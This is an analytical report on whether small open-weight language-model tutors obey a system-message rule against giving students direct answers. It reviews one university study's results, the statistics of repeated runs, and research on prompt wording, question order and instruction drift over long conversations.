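The most obvious difference is that the null-space test used a single question. A model that is good at withholding answers in general can still be bad at it on one problem, so Gemma 3's two results are compatible. If the null-space problem had been among the 29, five failures in ten runs would have made up nearly half of Gemma 3's 11 failures, and its score would still have been 96%.

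The results for Mistral and Qwen 3 need the opposite explanation, that the null-space problem was unusually easy for them to handle properly. This is plausible because finding a null space follows a standard procedure, so a tutor can list the steps and leave all the arithmetic to the student. Some of the assignment questions have no such procedure, and it is hard to say anything useful about them without giving the answer away.

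One question defines a function on the whole numbers, g(n) = 4n − 5, and asks whether it is "onto", meaning whether every whole number is a value of the function. The student must prove that it is or find a counterexample. It is not onto, because 4n − 5 = 0 only when n is 5/4. A tutor that suggests looking for a counterexample therefore reveals the answer. Another question asks for the dimension of the null space of a matrix with five rows, six columns and four pivot columns (the columns that contain a leading entry after row reduction). The dimension is the number of columns minus the number of pivot columns, so a tutor that states this rule leaves the student only the subtraction 6 − 4.

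Other assignment questions leave more room for guidance. In one, 5% of a factory's widgets are defective, a test catches 95% of the defective ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, and the student has to find the chance that a flagged widget is defective. Of 10,000 widgets, the test would flag 475 defective and 190 good ones, so the answer is 475 out of 665, or about 71%. A tutor can suggest finding the size of each group and comparing them, and leave the calculations to the student. The harder questions must have been manageable too, because the team accepted nearly all of Gemma 3's replies.

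The assignment questions also contain instructions of their own. In the null-space test, the team asked for help finding the null space, but the assignments, like most homework, ask for answers "with proper explanation" or tell the reader to prove something. A student who pastes such a question into the chat is telling the model to solve it in full, which contradicts the rule against direct answers. Mistral and Qwen 3 may be more inclined than Gemma 3 to follow the most recent instruction. The team could easily have tested this by rewording the same questions as requests for help, but did not.

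Several assignment questions also have more than one part, and a model that guides the student through three parts but solves the fourth has arguably broken the rule. The paper does not describe how the team scored such replies. If solving one part was enough to fail, that alone made the assignment test stricter than the null-space test.

#### The scoring and the reminder

The two tests also used slightly different criteria. On the null-space problem, the team counted whether a model offered guidance or the full solution, while on the assignments the guidance also had to be clear. Mistral, which scored 28%, may therefore have kept the rule more often than that but given unclear hints. The paper doesn't print the replies, which readers would need to check this.

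The reminder, which opens with "Don't solve this for me", may not have been used in every test. The team added it during development, after noticing that the models did not consistently withhold solutions. The assignment results almost certainly include it, since Katharakis and colleagues credit a "simple prompt-based adjustment" for Gemma 3's and Granite 3.3's success. It is much less clear whether the null-space results include it. The paper refers to the "initial architecture" when discussing the memory task from the same round of tests, but says after the null-space results that the "final architecture" was working.

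If the reminder was added after the null-space test, it might explain why Gemma 3 rose from 50% to 96% and Granite 3.3 from 67% to 90%. It would not explain why Mistral and Qwen 3 fell by about 50 percentage points, unless asking for the steps led them to carry the steps out. The average rate for the eight open models barely changed, from 50% on the null-space problem to 52% on the assignments. If both tests included the reminder, it explains none of the difference, and LLaMA 4 Scout solved the null-space problem in all six runs even though the student's message asked it not to.

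The differences between the questions seem the most likely main cause, with the scoring and perhaps the reminder also contributing. For a school, the assignment results are the better guide, since they cover far more questions, and the kind students actually bring. Gemma 3 and Granite 3.3 can clearly follow the rule on ordinary assignment questions. LLaMA 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 mostly failed in both tests, which suggests that they tend to give solutions. Lane and Kageler found a similarly low score for gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which earned 6% of the available points for hinting despite explicit instructions to withhold the answer. Mistral and Qwen 3 are harder to judge, because their low scores could reflect either broken rules or poor guidance.

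### The theory questions

The models' ranking nearly reverses on the 21 theory questions, which the team wrote to resemble those in the course's oral exam. LLaMA 4 Scout, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 20.6 out of 21, about the same as GPT-4o, while Gemma 3 came last with 10. Spearman's correlation between the eight open models' theory and assignment scores is −0.71.

A difference in the models' usual style of answering would produce this pattern. A model that explains everything in full does well on theory, where the team wanted a thorough answer, and badly on assignments, where it wanted the model to hold back. A model that turns every question into an outline of steps does the reverse. The reminder may have widened the gap, since the team describes adding it to every prompt. A student who wanted to know why linear independence matters for a basis would then have seemed to ask the tutor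 not to solve the question for them, and Gemma 3 could have lost marks by complying.

Gemma 3 may also have been worse at using the course material, but this is not a very satisfying explanation. In the development tests, it found the instructor's details in only two of six runs, a weakness that Katharakis and colleagues mention. But LLaMA 3.1 never found them and still answered 78% of the theory questions well.

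DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA 4 Scout had the lowest assignment scores, but their theory scores make a lack of subject knowledge an unlikely reason. Katharakis and colleagues suggest that the models that did well on theory and worse on assignments may have had "shortcomings in instructional alignment", meaning that they were less good at following this kind of instruction. That explanation fits the two lowest scorers well, but it fits Phi-4 less well. Phi-4 passed on 63% of the assignment questions while answering nearly all the theory questions, which makes it one of the better small models at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

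GPT-4o was the only model to do very well on both assignments and theory. It averaged about 48 successes over all 50 questions, while the best open model, Granite 3.3, averaged 40. The paper's claim that small models can match large ones therefore holds for only one type of question at a time. Gemma 3 and Granite 3.3 came close to GPT-4o or passed it on assignments, and Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 matched it on theory. A school that wants a homework helper could accept Gemma 3's tendency to withhold explanations of theory, but students revising for an oral exam would find it frustrating.

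### Can a system message reliably steer a small model?

Katharakis and colleagues conclude that a well-crafted system message "can reliably steer model behaviour in line with pedagogical goals". Their assignment results support this for Gemma 3 and Granite 3.3, and more weakly for LLaMA 3.1. But under the same system message, four of the eight open models gave passing responses to only about a third of the questions or fewer. A school that read only the conclusion could easily install one of those four.

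The more modest claim that the message works on the right model is easier to defend, but the study does not show how much of the good behaviour came from the message. The team never tested the tutor without the rule, so Gemma 3 might have answered homework questions with an outline of steps anyway. The team added the reminder because it found the system message insufficient. The assignment results most likely show the combined effect of the message and the reminder, and they do not show how much each contributed.

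The team acknowledges some of this, calling the tutor a proof of concept, describing the tests as limited, and warning that results may differ in other subjects. It planned to train the best models further on course data, try larger ones, and pilot the tutor in several courses in autumn 2025, with surveys, interviews and measures of learning. Katharakis and colleagues published the study in the proceedings of the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences in January 2026, but do not appear to have published any pilot results by December 2026.

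The pilot may belong to a larger programme. Copenhagen Business School's *CBS AI Pilot Projects Launch at Official Kick-Off Event* describes 14 teaching projects due to run from autumn 2025 to autumn 2026, with funding until January 2027. They include personalised tutor bots, though the announcement does not name this pilot. The school promises updates on its page about the projects but gives no findings there. Until some appear, the evidence on these eight models comes entirely from questions that the researchers chose and entered themselves, not from students trying to get answers.

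## Repeated runs: how much a handful of trials can show

When Katharakis and colleagues gave each model the null-space problem six times, seven of the eight open models and GPT-4o passed on some runs and failed on others. The question and settings stayed the same, and only the order of the tasks changed. A school that tested one of these tutors once before adopting it would learn very little about its reliability, and even six tests would leave considerable uncertainty.

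### Why the same question gets different replies

Most of the variation probably comes from the random draw that picks each token. Draws near the start of a reply matter most, because every later token depends on the ones before it. A reply that opens with "To find the null space, we row-reduce" will most likely do the row reduction, while one that opens with "What have you tried so far?" will probably give a hint. At the university tutor's temperature of 0.4, these draws alone can explain a score like three passes in six.

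At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the same input should always give the same reply. In practice it often does not, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model does billions of such calculations for each token, and a difference in the last digit can swap the top two tokens when their scores are almost equal.

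The order of the additions can depend on other users' requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics card gives exactly the same result every time it repeats one multiplication on the same data. But a busy server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a change in batch size can change how the software groups the additions. A student could therefore get a different reply because classmates were using the tutor at the same time.

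Repeated runs can still differ when a server handles one student at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested models at temperature 0, with one request at a time, and traced the remaining variation to caching. A server stores its calculations for text it has already processed and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. Chat tutors rely heavily on this because every turn resends the whole conversation. Repeated runs matched in every token when reuse was switched off, but with it on, the results depended on what the server had stored. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compressed to four bits, ran the same set of multi-step tasks twice on llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. At the program's default settings, the second run differed from the first in 20 to 29% of the tasks, depending on the order of the tasks.

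Those percentages count any changed token, however trivial. On school mathematics problems, caching changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also found that rounding differences hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, and matter mainly for those between 0.2 and 0.8. These differences could change the response of a model that is about equally likely to give a hint or a solution, but they are unlikely to overturn a strong tendency toward either.

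An operator can make a model's replies exactly repeatable by using software that always adds numbers in the same order, but this slows the server. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server's output fell by 56% when a single request in the batch needed a fixed order. Repeatability also wouldn't make the model more obedient, because if its most likely reply to a question is the full solution, it will give that solution every time.

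### What six runs can show

A model's true pass rate on a question is the share of runs it would pass over a very large number of runs. Six runs only estimate it. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result. For five passes in six, that range is 36% to 99.6%. These are the limits because a model with a true rate of 36% would pass five or more times in only 2.5% of six-run tests, and one with a true rate of 99.6% would pass five or fewer times in only 2.5% of them.

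| Passes on the null-space problem | Models | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | Mistral, Qwen 3, GPT-4o | 36% to 99.6% |
| 4 of 6 | Granite 3.3 | 22% to 96% |
| 3 of 6 | LLaMA 3.1, Gemma 3, Phi-4 | 12% to 88% |
| 1 of 6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4% to 64% |
| 0 of 6 | LLaMA 4 Scout | 0% to 46% |

A model that passes five runs out of six could be one that almost never gives the solution away, or one that does so more than half the time. The intervals also account only for random variation, not scoring mistakes, and are calculated as if the six runs were exact repeats, even though the order of the tasks differed.

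Fisher's exact test can check whether two models really differ. In six runs each, Mistral passed five times and Gemma 3 passed three times, for a total of eight passes in twelve runs. If the two models had the same true pass rate, every way of placing those eight passes among the twelve runs would be equally likely. Of the 495 ways, 270 split the passes at least as unevenly as five to three. The p-value is 270/495, or about 0.55, so two equally obedient models would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. Mistral's five passes and LLaMA 4 Scout's zero give a p-value of about 0.015, because only 12 of 792 arrangements are as uneven.

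Only three of the 36 possible pairs among the nine models have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and all three are between LLaMA 4 Scout and a model that passed five times. With so many comparisons, a p-value of 0.015 is not very strong evidence by itself, but the difference is believable here because Scout also passed only 11% of the assignment questions. The null-space test gives almost no information about how the other eight models rank. If two models had true pass rates of 83% and 50%, a tester would need about 35 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

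Ruling out rare failures takes even more runs. Suppose a school will accept a tutor that breaks the rule less than 5% of the time. A model that fails 5% of the time has a 0.95ⁿ chance of completing n runs without a failure. That chance first drops below 5% at n = 59, so the school needs 59 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. For a limit of 10% it would need 29 clean runs, and for 1% it would need 299. If one run fails, the school needs 93 runs in total, rather than 59, to meet the 5% limit. Six clean runs, which none of the models managed, would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 39%.

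### From a rate to what a class sees

A tutor has to pass repeatedly, because students ask more than one question. If it passes each question with probability 5/6, independently of the others, the chance that it passes ten in a row is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. In a class of 30 where everyone asks ten questions, about 25 students would see at least one failure. At Gemma 3's 96% pass rate on the assignment questions, the chance of ten passes in a row rises to 68%, but about 10 of the 30 students would still see a failure. For 95% of students to get through ten questions without one, the tutor would have to pass 99.5% of the time.

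The uncertainty in the pass rate grows in the same way. If a model passes five of six trials, the confidence interval for its pass rate is so wide that its chance of passing ten in a row could be anywhere from practically zero to 96%.

The calculation also assumes independence, which is doubtful because some questions are harder to handle than others. Suppose the tutor always passes eight of the ten questions on a homework sheet and passes each of the other two one time in six. The average pass rate is still 5/6, but a student who asks all ten has only a 1 in 36 chance, or about 3%, of seeing no failures. For a fixed set of questions, the chance of passing them all is the product of the separate pass rates, and for a given average that product is largest when the rates are equal.

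Replies within one conversation can also influence each other, since the model's earlier replies are part of its input for the next one. If the first reply determined the rest, 83% of conversations would contain only hints and 17% would contain ten solutions. An average compliance rate of 5/6 is compatible with anywhere from 0% to 83% of conversations containing no solutions, depending on how the failures are distributed across conversations. Students are not independent either, because one who gets a full solution can share it with the class.

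### Three kinds of reliability

A tutor can be reliable across repeats of the same message, across different wordings of the same request, or across different questions. A model may do well on one of these and badly on another, and each has its own measure.

| What changes between tries | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same prompt, run k times | pass^k | the average of pᵏ over all prompts, where p is a prompt's true pass rate |
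| The wording or small details of a request | reliable@k | 1 if the model passes all k versions and 0 otherwise, averaged over all requests |
| The question | compliance rate | the average of p over all questions |

*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) notes that researchers already use pass^k for AI agents, for example in the benchmark τ-bench. If c of n runs of a prompt pass, pass^k can be estimated as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run passed. On the null-space problem, Mistral and Qwen 3 each passed five of six runs. Of the 20 possible sets of three runs, 10 contain only passes, so each model's estimated pass^3 is 50%. Gemma 3 passed three of six, so only one of the 20 sets contains only passes, and its estimate is 5%.

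*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced reliable@k, which uses different versions of a request, called "cousin prompts". For a tutor, these might be "How do I find the null space of this matrix?", "Null space of this matrix?" and the same question about a matrix with one entry changed. Reliable@k is closer than pass^k to what happens in a class, where 30 students with the same homework rarely type the same message.

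The null-space test is the only tutoring result here that repeats one prompt and reports the count, and it covers only one question. The assignment test in the same study repeated its 29 questions ten times, but Katharakis and colleagues report only the averages, which aren't enough to calculate pass^k. For example, Qwen 3's pass^10 would be 34% if it always passed the same ten questions, but nearly zero if its passes were spread evenly over all 29.

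Because the counts are missing, it is also unclear how precise the averages are. Of Gemma 3's 290 replies, 279 passed. If those were 290 independent trials, the 95% interval for its pass rate would run from about 93 to 98%. But if the model behaved the same way each time it saw a given question, the repeated runs would add no information, and the test would have only 29 independent trials. Twenty-eight passes in 29 would give an interval from about 82 to 99.9%. The correct interval is probably somewhere between these two in width. A school that wants to know how a tutor will do on homework in general therefore learns more from asking 60 different questions once each than from asking six questions ten times each. It needs repeats only to find out whether a particular question is safe.

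Lane and Kageler measured only the third kind. Their hint score is based on one reply to each of eight debugging questions, and they give no confidence intervals or estimates of variation. They ran every model twice, but with two different system messages, so the second run is not a repeat of the first. Generating more replies would have been easy, but a person had to check the judge model's scores each time. Lane and Kageler say that measuring run-to-run variation will stay impractical until a reliable automatic judge exists.

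The leakage study by Zhao and colleagues is much larger, with 240 mathematics problems and results averaged over three runs. Even one run of 240 problems would be enough to estimate a leakage rate near 50% to within about six percentage points. Its averages are therefore far more precise than those of the other two studies, but they do not show whether the same problems leaked in each run. The study also comes closest to measuring the second kind of reliability, because the simulated student asks for the answer in several ways and a conversation counts as clean only if the tutor withholds it every time. But the requests all come in one conversation, from a student who is trying to get the tutor to break the rule. None of these studies gives a tutor many ordinary wordings of the same homework question in separate conversations.

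### Repeating the same question on other tasks

The larger studies of repeated and reworded prompts measured multiple-choice answers, compliance with formatting instructions, and refusals of harmful requests. None of them tested a tutor or a rule against giving direct answers, so their results apply to tutoring only by analogy.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open-weight models each question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, and MedQA, a set of 1,273 five-option questions from the American medical licensing exam. Most of the models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and three medium-sized ones had roughly 50 to 80 billion. The paper gives the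 number of models as 26, but its tables list 18 different ones, eight of which were run on both tests.

For some of the models, the table gives the share of MMLU-Redux questions on which each was consistent. Unlike base models, "instruct" models have been trained to follow instructions, as the models in tutors normally have.

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
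| Granite 3.2 8B Instruct | 78% | 60% | 48% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

Pinhanez and colleagues report that small models at low temperature are typically consistent on 50 to 80% of questions, compared with 96 to 99% for medium models. A few small models fall outside that range. A 2-billion-parameter Granite base model was consistent on only 24% of the general-knowledge questions, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra medical training reached 96% on MedQA. Small models can therefore be very consistent on material they have trained for. The medium models may also have an unfair advantage, because larger models are more likely to have seen the benchmark questions during training, as Pinhanez and colleagues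 point out.

The models' average scores hardly moved between repetitions, even though their individual answers changed, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Llama 3 8B Instruct at temperature 0.7 averaged 63.4% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across the ten repetitions, yet it was inconsistent on 38% of the questions. The same could easily happen in a tutoring test, so ten runs with nearly identical totals would not show that a student who asks the same question twice will get the same treatment.

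A model can also be consistently wrong. At temperature 0.3, DeepSeek LLM 7B was consistent on 74% of the questions, but it was right on only 55% of those. Similarly, in tutoring, LLaMA 4 Scout was the most consistent model on the null-space problem, and it gave the solution away every time.

It is hard to know whether a tutor's compliance would vary more or less than these answers. A tutoring reply may run to hundreds of tokens, each another chance to give away the solution, while a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so compliance could vary more. But it could also vary less, because hundreds of differently worded replies can all count as hints. The null-space results suggest the variation is at least as large, since seven of the eight open models gave mixed results, but they come from only one question.

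Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, studied whether models refuse requests they should refuse, which is closer to a no-answer rule. In the first part, Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, answered each prompt 100 times at each of three temperatures. It failed in about 5.5% of replies at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Lowering the temperature reduced failures a little, but most remained, as one would expect if they come mainly from the model's tendencies and only partly from random sampling.

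The second part compared four models, three of them open-weight, on about 225 prompts. With three replies per prompt, 82% of model-prompt pairs showed no failures. With more replies, some of these pairs failed occasionally, and most estimates settled only after 20 to 50 replies. Models with similar scores on the three-reply test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two on the longer one.

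Broadwater concludes that short tests systematically underestimate risk, which is too strong if "risk" means the average failure rate. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, about 86% of three-reply tests will show no failure, but the rest will show a failure rate of a third or more, and over many such tests the average comes out at 5%. A short test with many prompts can therefore estimate the overall rate quite well, but it cannot identify the prompts that fail occasionally. Similarly, a teacher who tries each homework question three times and sees only hints cannot tell which questions will occasionally get a direct answer.

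### Changing the wording

Dong and colleagues built their benchmark, IFEval++, from 541 instructions that a program can check, such as a request for a blog post of at least 400 words. They wrote nine variants of each instruction. Three only reworded it, three added a harmless extra instruction, and three changed a detail, such as the number of words. They ran 46 models at temperature 0, with one reply per prompt, and counted how often each model passed all ten versions of an instruction.

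Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the largest drop. It passed 58.0% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions in only 22.2% of cases, a relative fall of 61.8%. GPT-5 had the smallest relative fall, 18.3%, from 95.9% to 78.4%. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, which is closer to what a school might run, fell from 84.3% to 61.6%. It ranked 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts but 7th on reliable@10, so a model's ordinary score is an imperfect guide to how well it handles variation.

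Rewording accounts for only part of these drops. With just the original prompt and its three rewordings, Qwen3-0.6B passed all four versions in 41.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 90.4%. Both did worse on the versions with an extra instruction or a changed detail. Students vary their questions in all these ways, for instance by adding "and keep it short."

These results also show that real failures can be far from independent. If each of the ten versions had failed independently at the rate of the original prompts, Qwen3-0.6B would have passed all ten in about 0.4% of cases and GPT-5 in about 66%. Both passed all ten much more often than that, so their failures must have clustered on certain requests. If tutors behave the same way, most students will get through most questions without trouble, but on a few questions the tutor will give many students the answer however they word their requests.

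Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave ten instruct models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same classification and reasoning tasks in several wordings and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the gap was 8 percentage points for Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and 50 points for Mistral 7B, which is almost twice the size. Across the five benchmarks, the correlation between size and the gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, and none was statistically significant. Ten models are too few to rule out much, but the results give a school no reason to expect an 8-billion-parameter model to be steadier across wordings than one half its size.

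A model that is steady on one task may not be steady on another. Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters had a gap of only 3 points on SST-2 but 61 points on AG News, which involves sorting news stories by topic. A school would therefore have to test the wording of its own students' questions. Mistral's 50-point gap hints that the wording of the assignment questions may have lowered its score in the university course, but the tasks are too different to show more than that.

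Some apparent instability can come from the scoring. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering a multiple-choice science test, measured accuracy fell by 72 to 88% because the scoring program read only the first character of each reply. Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered nearly all of the loss. In a tutoring test, a filter that misses answers in some formats could make a model seem to obey in some runs and disobey in others.

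## Question order and earlier turns

A tutor's reply can also depend on earlier turns in the conversation. One student may open with the null-space problem and get a hint, while another asks it after two other questions and gets the full solution. If the question's position caused the difference, it is an order effect.

Question order is known to affect answers in opinion polls. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which half the respondents rated Bill Clinton's honesty before Al Gore's, and the other half rated Gore first. When each politician came first, 50% called Clinton honest and 68% called Gore honest. When each came second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3. No single interview could have revealed this effect, so the pollsters needed two large groups that differed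 only in the order of the questions. A test of a tutor likewise needs two large sets of conversations that differ only in question order.

Without such a comparison, readers can mistake other effects for an order effect. A tutor that gives hints half the time will give them in some orders and not in others by chance alone. A question near the end of a conversation also has more text before it, and the amount of text may matter more than its content. The simulated students in Zhao and colleagues' study also kept trying to extract the answer, so a tutor that gave in late may have reacted to their persistence rather than to the question's position.

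### Six orders, each run once

In the university test, Katharakis and colleagues kept the eigenvalue question and its follow-up together, so the three tasks could go in six orders. They ran each model once in each order. For each model, the null-space problem came first in two runs, second in two and last in two.

The paper reports that the models' accuracy depended on question order "in some cases". It does not name the cases, and for each task it gives only the number of runs out of six that each model passed. Eight of the nine models passed some runs and failed others on the null-space problem, compared with four on the eigenvalue follow-up and two on the question about the instructor. These mixed totals are weak evidence that order mattered, because a model with a 50% chance of passing each run, regardless of order, has a 97% chance of a mixed total.

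Even a run-by-run record could not establish an order effect for a single model. Granite 3.3, for example, failed two of its six runs. Even if the null-space problem came last in both, that would be weak evidence, because two failures picked at random would have the problem in the same position one time in five (3 of the 15 possible pairs of runs). The strongest possible evidence would be a model that passed only the two runs with the problem in a position the team had singled out beforehand. That result would have a p-value of 1/15, or about 0.07, so no comparison of one position with the others could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

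Two of the six orders are also the same test for the null-space problem, because both put it first, before the model has read any other question. If a model gave a hint in one of these runs and the solution in the other, question order cannot be the reason. Publishing these nine pairs of results, one per model, would have given a rough measure of chance variation. Combining the nine models would also have given 18 runs with the problem in each position, enough to reveal a very large effect shared by all the models, though an effect that helped some models and hurt others would cancel out.

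A better test would run each of the six orders 20 times. The null-space problem would then appear 40 times in each position, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 30 percentage points between two positions, such as 65% against 35%. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 390 runs in each position. The smaller test is practical because, for nine models, it would require scoring 1,080 replies to the null-space problem, about a quarter of the number the team scored in its main evaluation.

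That test would show whether position matters, but not why. To separate length from content, a tester could keep the number of earlier questions fixed and change what they are about. As another control, the tester could ask the same questions outside the conversation. *DIAL* (2026) makes this comparison for a technique that steers a model towards a requested concept as it writes, and reports lower scores on turns 2 to 10 of a conversation than on the same requests asked alone. The comparison would work equally well for a no-answer rule, although steering is not a system message.

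Question order could also have affected the larger test of 29 assignment questions. The paper calls these "multi-turn" tasks but does not explain whether each one began a new conversation. If the questions shared a conversation, each model may have kept giving whatever it gave first, whether hints or solutions. That would push scores towards the extremes and might account for part of the gap between Gemma 3's 96% and Mistral's 28%. This is a guess, but the team could check it against its logs.

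### How a model's own replies affect the next one

A model's input at each turn includes its own earlier replies. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the effect of a single earlier answer in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each conversation had two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and compared the probability of "Yes" on the second question. The two versions were otherwise identical, so any difference came from that word.

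The average change was 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. A first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for every pair of questions in the smallest Qwen3 model, but for only 19% of pairs in Llama 3.1 8B. Across all the models, this share ranged from 12% to 100%. Some reversals make sense, since someone who considers chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby, but the content of the questions cannot explain the differences between models, because they all had the same pairs. In one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share rose from 12% to 81% when the system message cast the model as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

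Armstrong's one-word answers differ greatly from tutoring replies, and a person inserted them. They still give reason to doubt that one direct answer always makes the next more likely. An earlier direct answer could have opposite effects in two models, and an operator who rewrites the system message could reverse the effect without noticing.

Kang's pilot test of the same Qwen3 model also shows how hard these effects are to measure. The model was almost certain of its answers for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. When a model is this certain, changing the question order either barely affects the answer or flips it completely. Some results also changed when Kang swapped the labels that stood for yes and no. A test with only a few questions could therefore miss an order effect entirely or make it look much larger than it is.

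Studies of longer replies also suggest that a model can rely too heavily on what it wrote before. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a judge model to examine 150 real conversations and found signs of this in about 14% of turns. In one case, the model carried settings from earlier code into code for a different method. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites evidence that a model recovers much of the accuracy it loses in long conversations if the software removes its earlier replies and keeps only the user's messages. This would cause problems in tutoring, because the model needs to see its earlier hints when a student writes "I tried your second hint".

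*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) provides the closest evidence that good replies lead to more good replies. In it, one model took over a conversation that another had begun. On a test where instructions accumulate from turn to turn, a weaker model could do better when it continued from the replies of a model that followed instructions well. By analogy, a tutoring model that has given three hints may be more likely to give a fourth. The models tested came from providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the result may not apply to small open-weight models.

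Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with tutors. Researchers could do so simply by inserting a hint as the tutor's first reply in half the conversations and a worked solution in the other half, then asking the same second question in all of them.

### Whether the rule fades

One theory is that the rule loses influence as the conversation grows because the model has to spread its attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token, over more text. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues proposed this explanation in a 2024 study after finding significant drift from the system message's instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

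Other studies have measured similar declines for instructions about form and style. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 240 conversations in which the user's requirements changed. The model met 89% of the current requirements at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. A no-answer rule is easier to track because it is a single rule that never changes.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) included a test in which ten open-weight models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, had to follow one fixed instruction, such as a limit on reply length, through simulated conversations of 50 turns. The share of replies that followed the instruction fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. The instruction came in the user's first message, though, and models might keep following a system message for longer because developers train them to give it priority.

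In another version of the test, the user replaced the instruction with a new one every five or ten turns. Compliance returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, so a long conversation did not stop the models from following a new instruction. The decline seems to depend more on how much has happened since the instruction than on the conversation's total length, although it was often steeper after a replacement than at the start. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives a small example of the same recovery, in which Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit on the second and third turns and met it again after a reminder on the fourth.

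A model may also break a rule it can still recall. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested commercial models in six-turn conversations that filled at most 6.3% of the models' context windows, and argues that forgetting cannot explain their failures. Small models may have more trouble keeping track of requirements. When *StateWise* had Llama 3.1 8B write out the current requirements before each reply, the list was correct only 0.3% of the time.

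None of this work tests whether a model becomes less likely to follow a no-answer rule as a student asks ordinary questions. In the university test, at most three questions came before the null-space problem, so any such decline probably had little effect there. Where the team used the reminder, it would also have repeated the rule next to each question.

A rule can disappear if the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once. Some programs then drop the oldest messages, and a poorly designed one could drop the system message too. Canaverde and colleagues used a sliding window of this kind for conversations that became too long, but did not set out to measure its effect. Without the system message, a tutor model has no instruction to withhold direct answers, so the operator needs to make sure that the software always keeps that message,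 especially if the window is set small to save memory.

### Longer dialogues in SAFETUTORS

SAFETUTORS, the benchmark of harmful tutoring by Hazra and colleagues, tested GPT-5-mini and ten open-weight models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer dialogues in mathematics, physics and chemistry. "Pedagogical" failures rose from 17.7% on single questions to 77.8% in dialogues.

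These figures do not measure obedience to a no-answer rule. The paper prints no system message for the tutors and mentions no instruction to withhold answers. The failures that rose so sharply are also not direct answers, but belong to a category that covers treating the tutor as an unquestionable authority, becoming dependent on it, and growing emotionally attached to it.

Much of the rise could come from the way the benchmark counts failures. A dialogue has five to eight turns and counts as a failure if the problem appears "at any point". If each reply independently had a 17.7% chance of failing, between 62% and 79% of dialogues would contain a failure, depending on their length, and the reported 77.8% is within that range. The jump from 17.7% to 77.8% is therefore not good evidence that tutors get worse as a dialogue goes on. Conversation may still have an effect, since the replies are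 not really independent and the judge models had different instructions for the two formats.

Two other categories are closer to answer-giving. "Cognitive" failures include supplying the final answer or a full solution path, and in mathematics they rose from 73% on single questions to 87% in dialogues. "Behavioural" failures include doing a student's assignment, and the ten open-weight models' average in mathematics rose from 74% to 83%. If each reply in a dialogue failed independently at the single-question rate, five or more chances to fail would produce a failure in nearly every dialogue. The actual rises were much smaller, which suggests that the average reply in a dialogue was no worse than a reply to a single question, and may well have been better.

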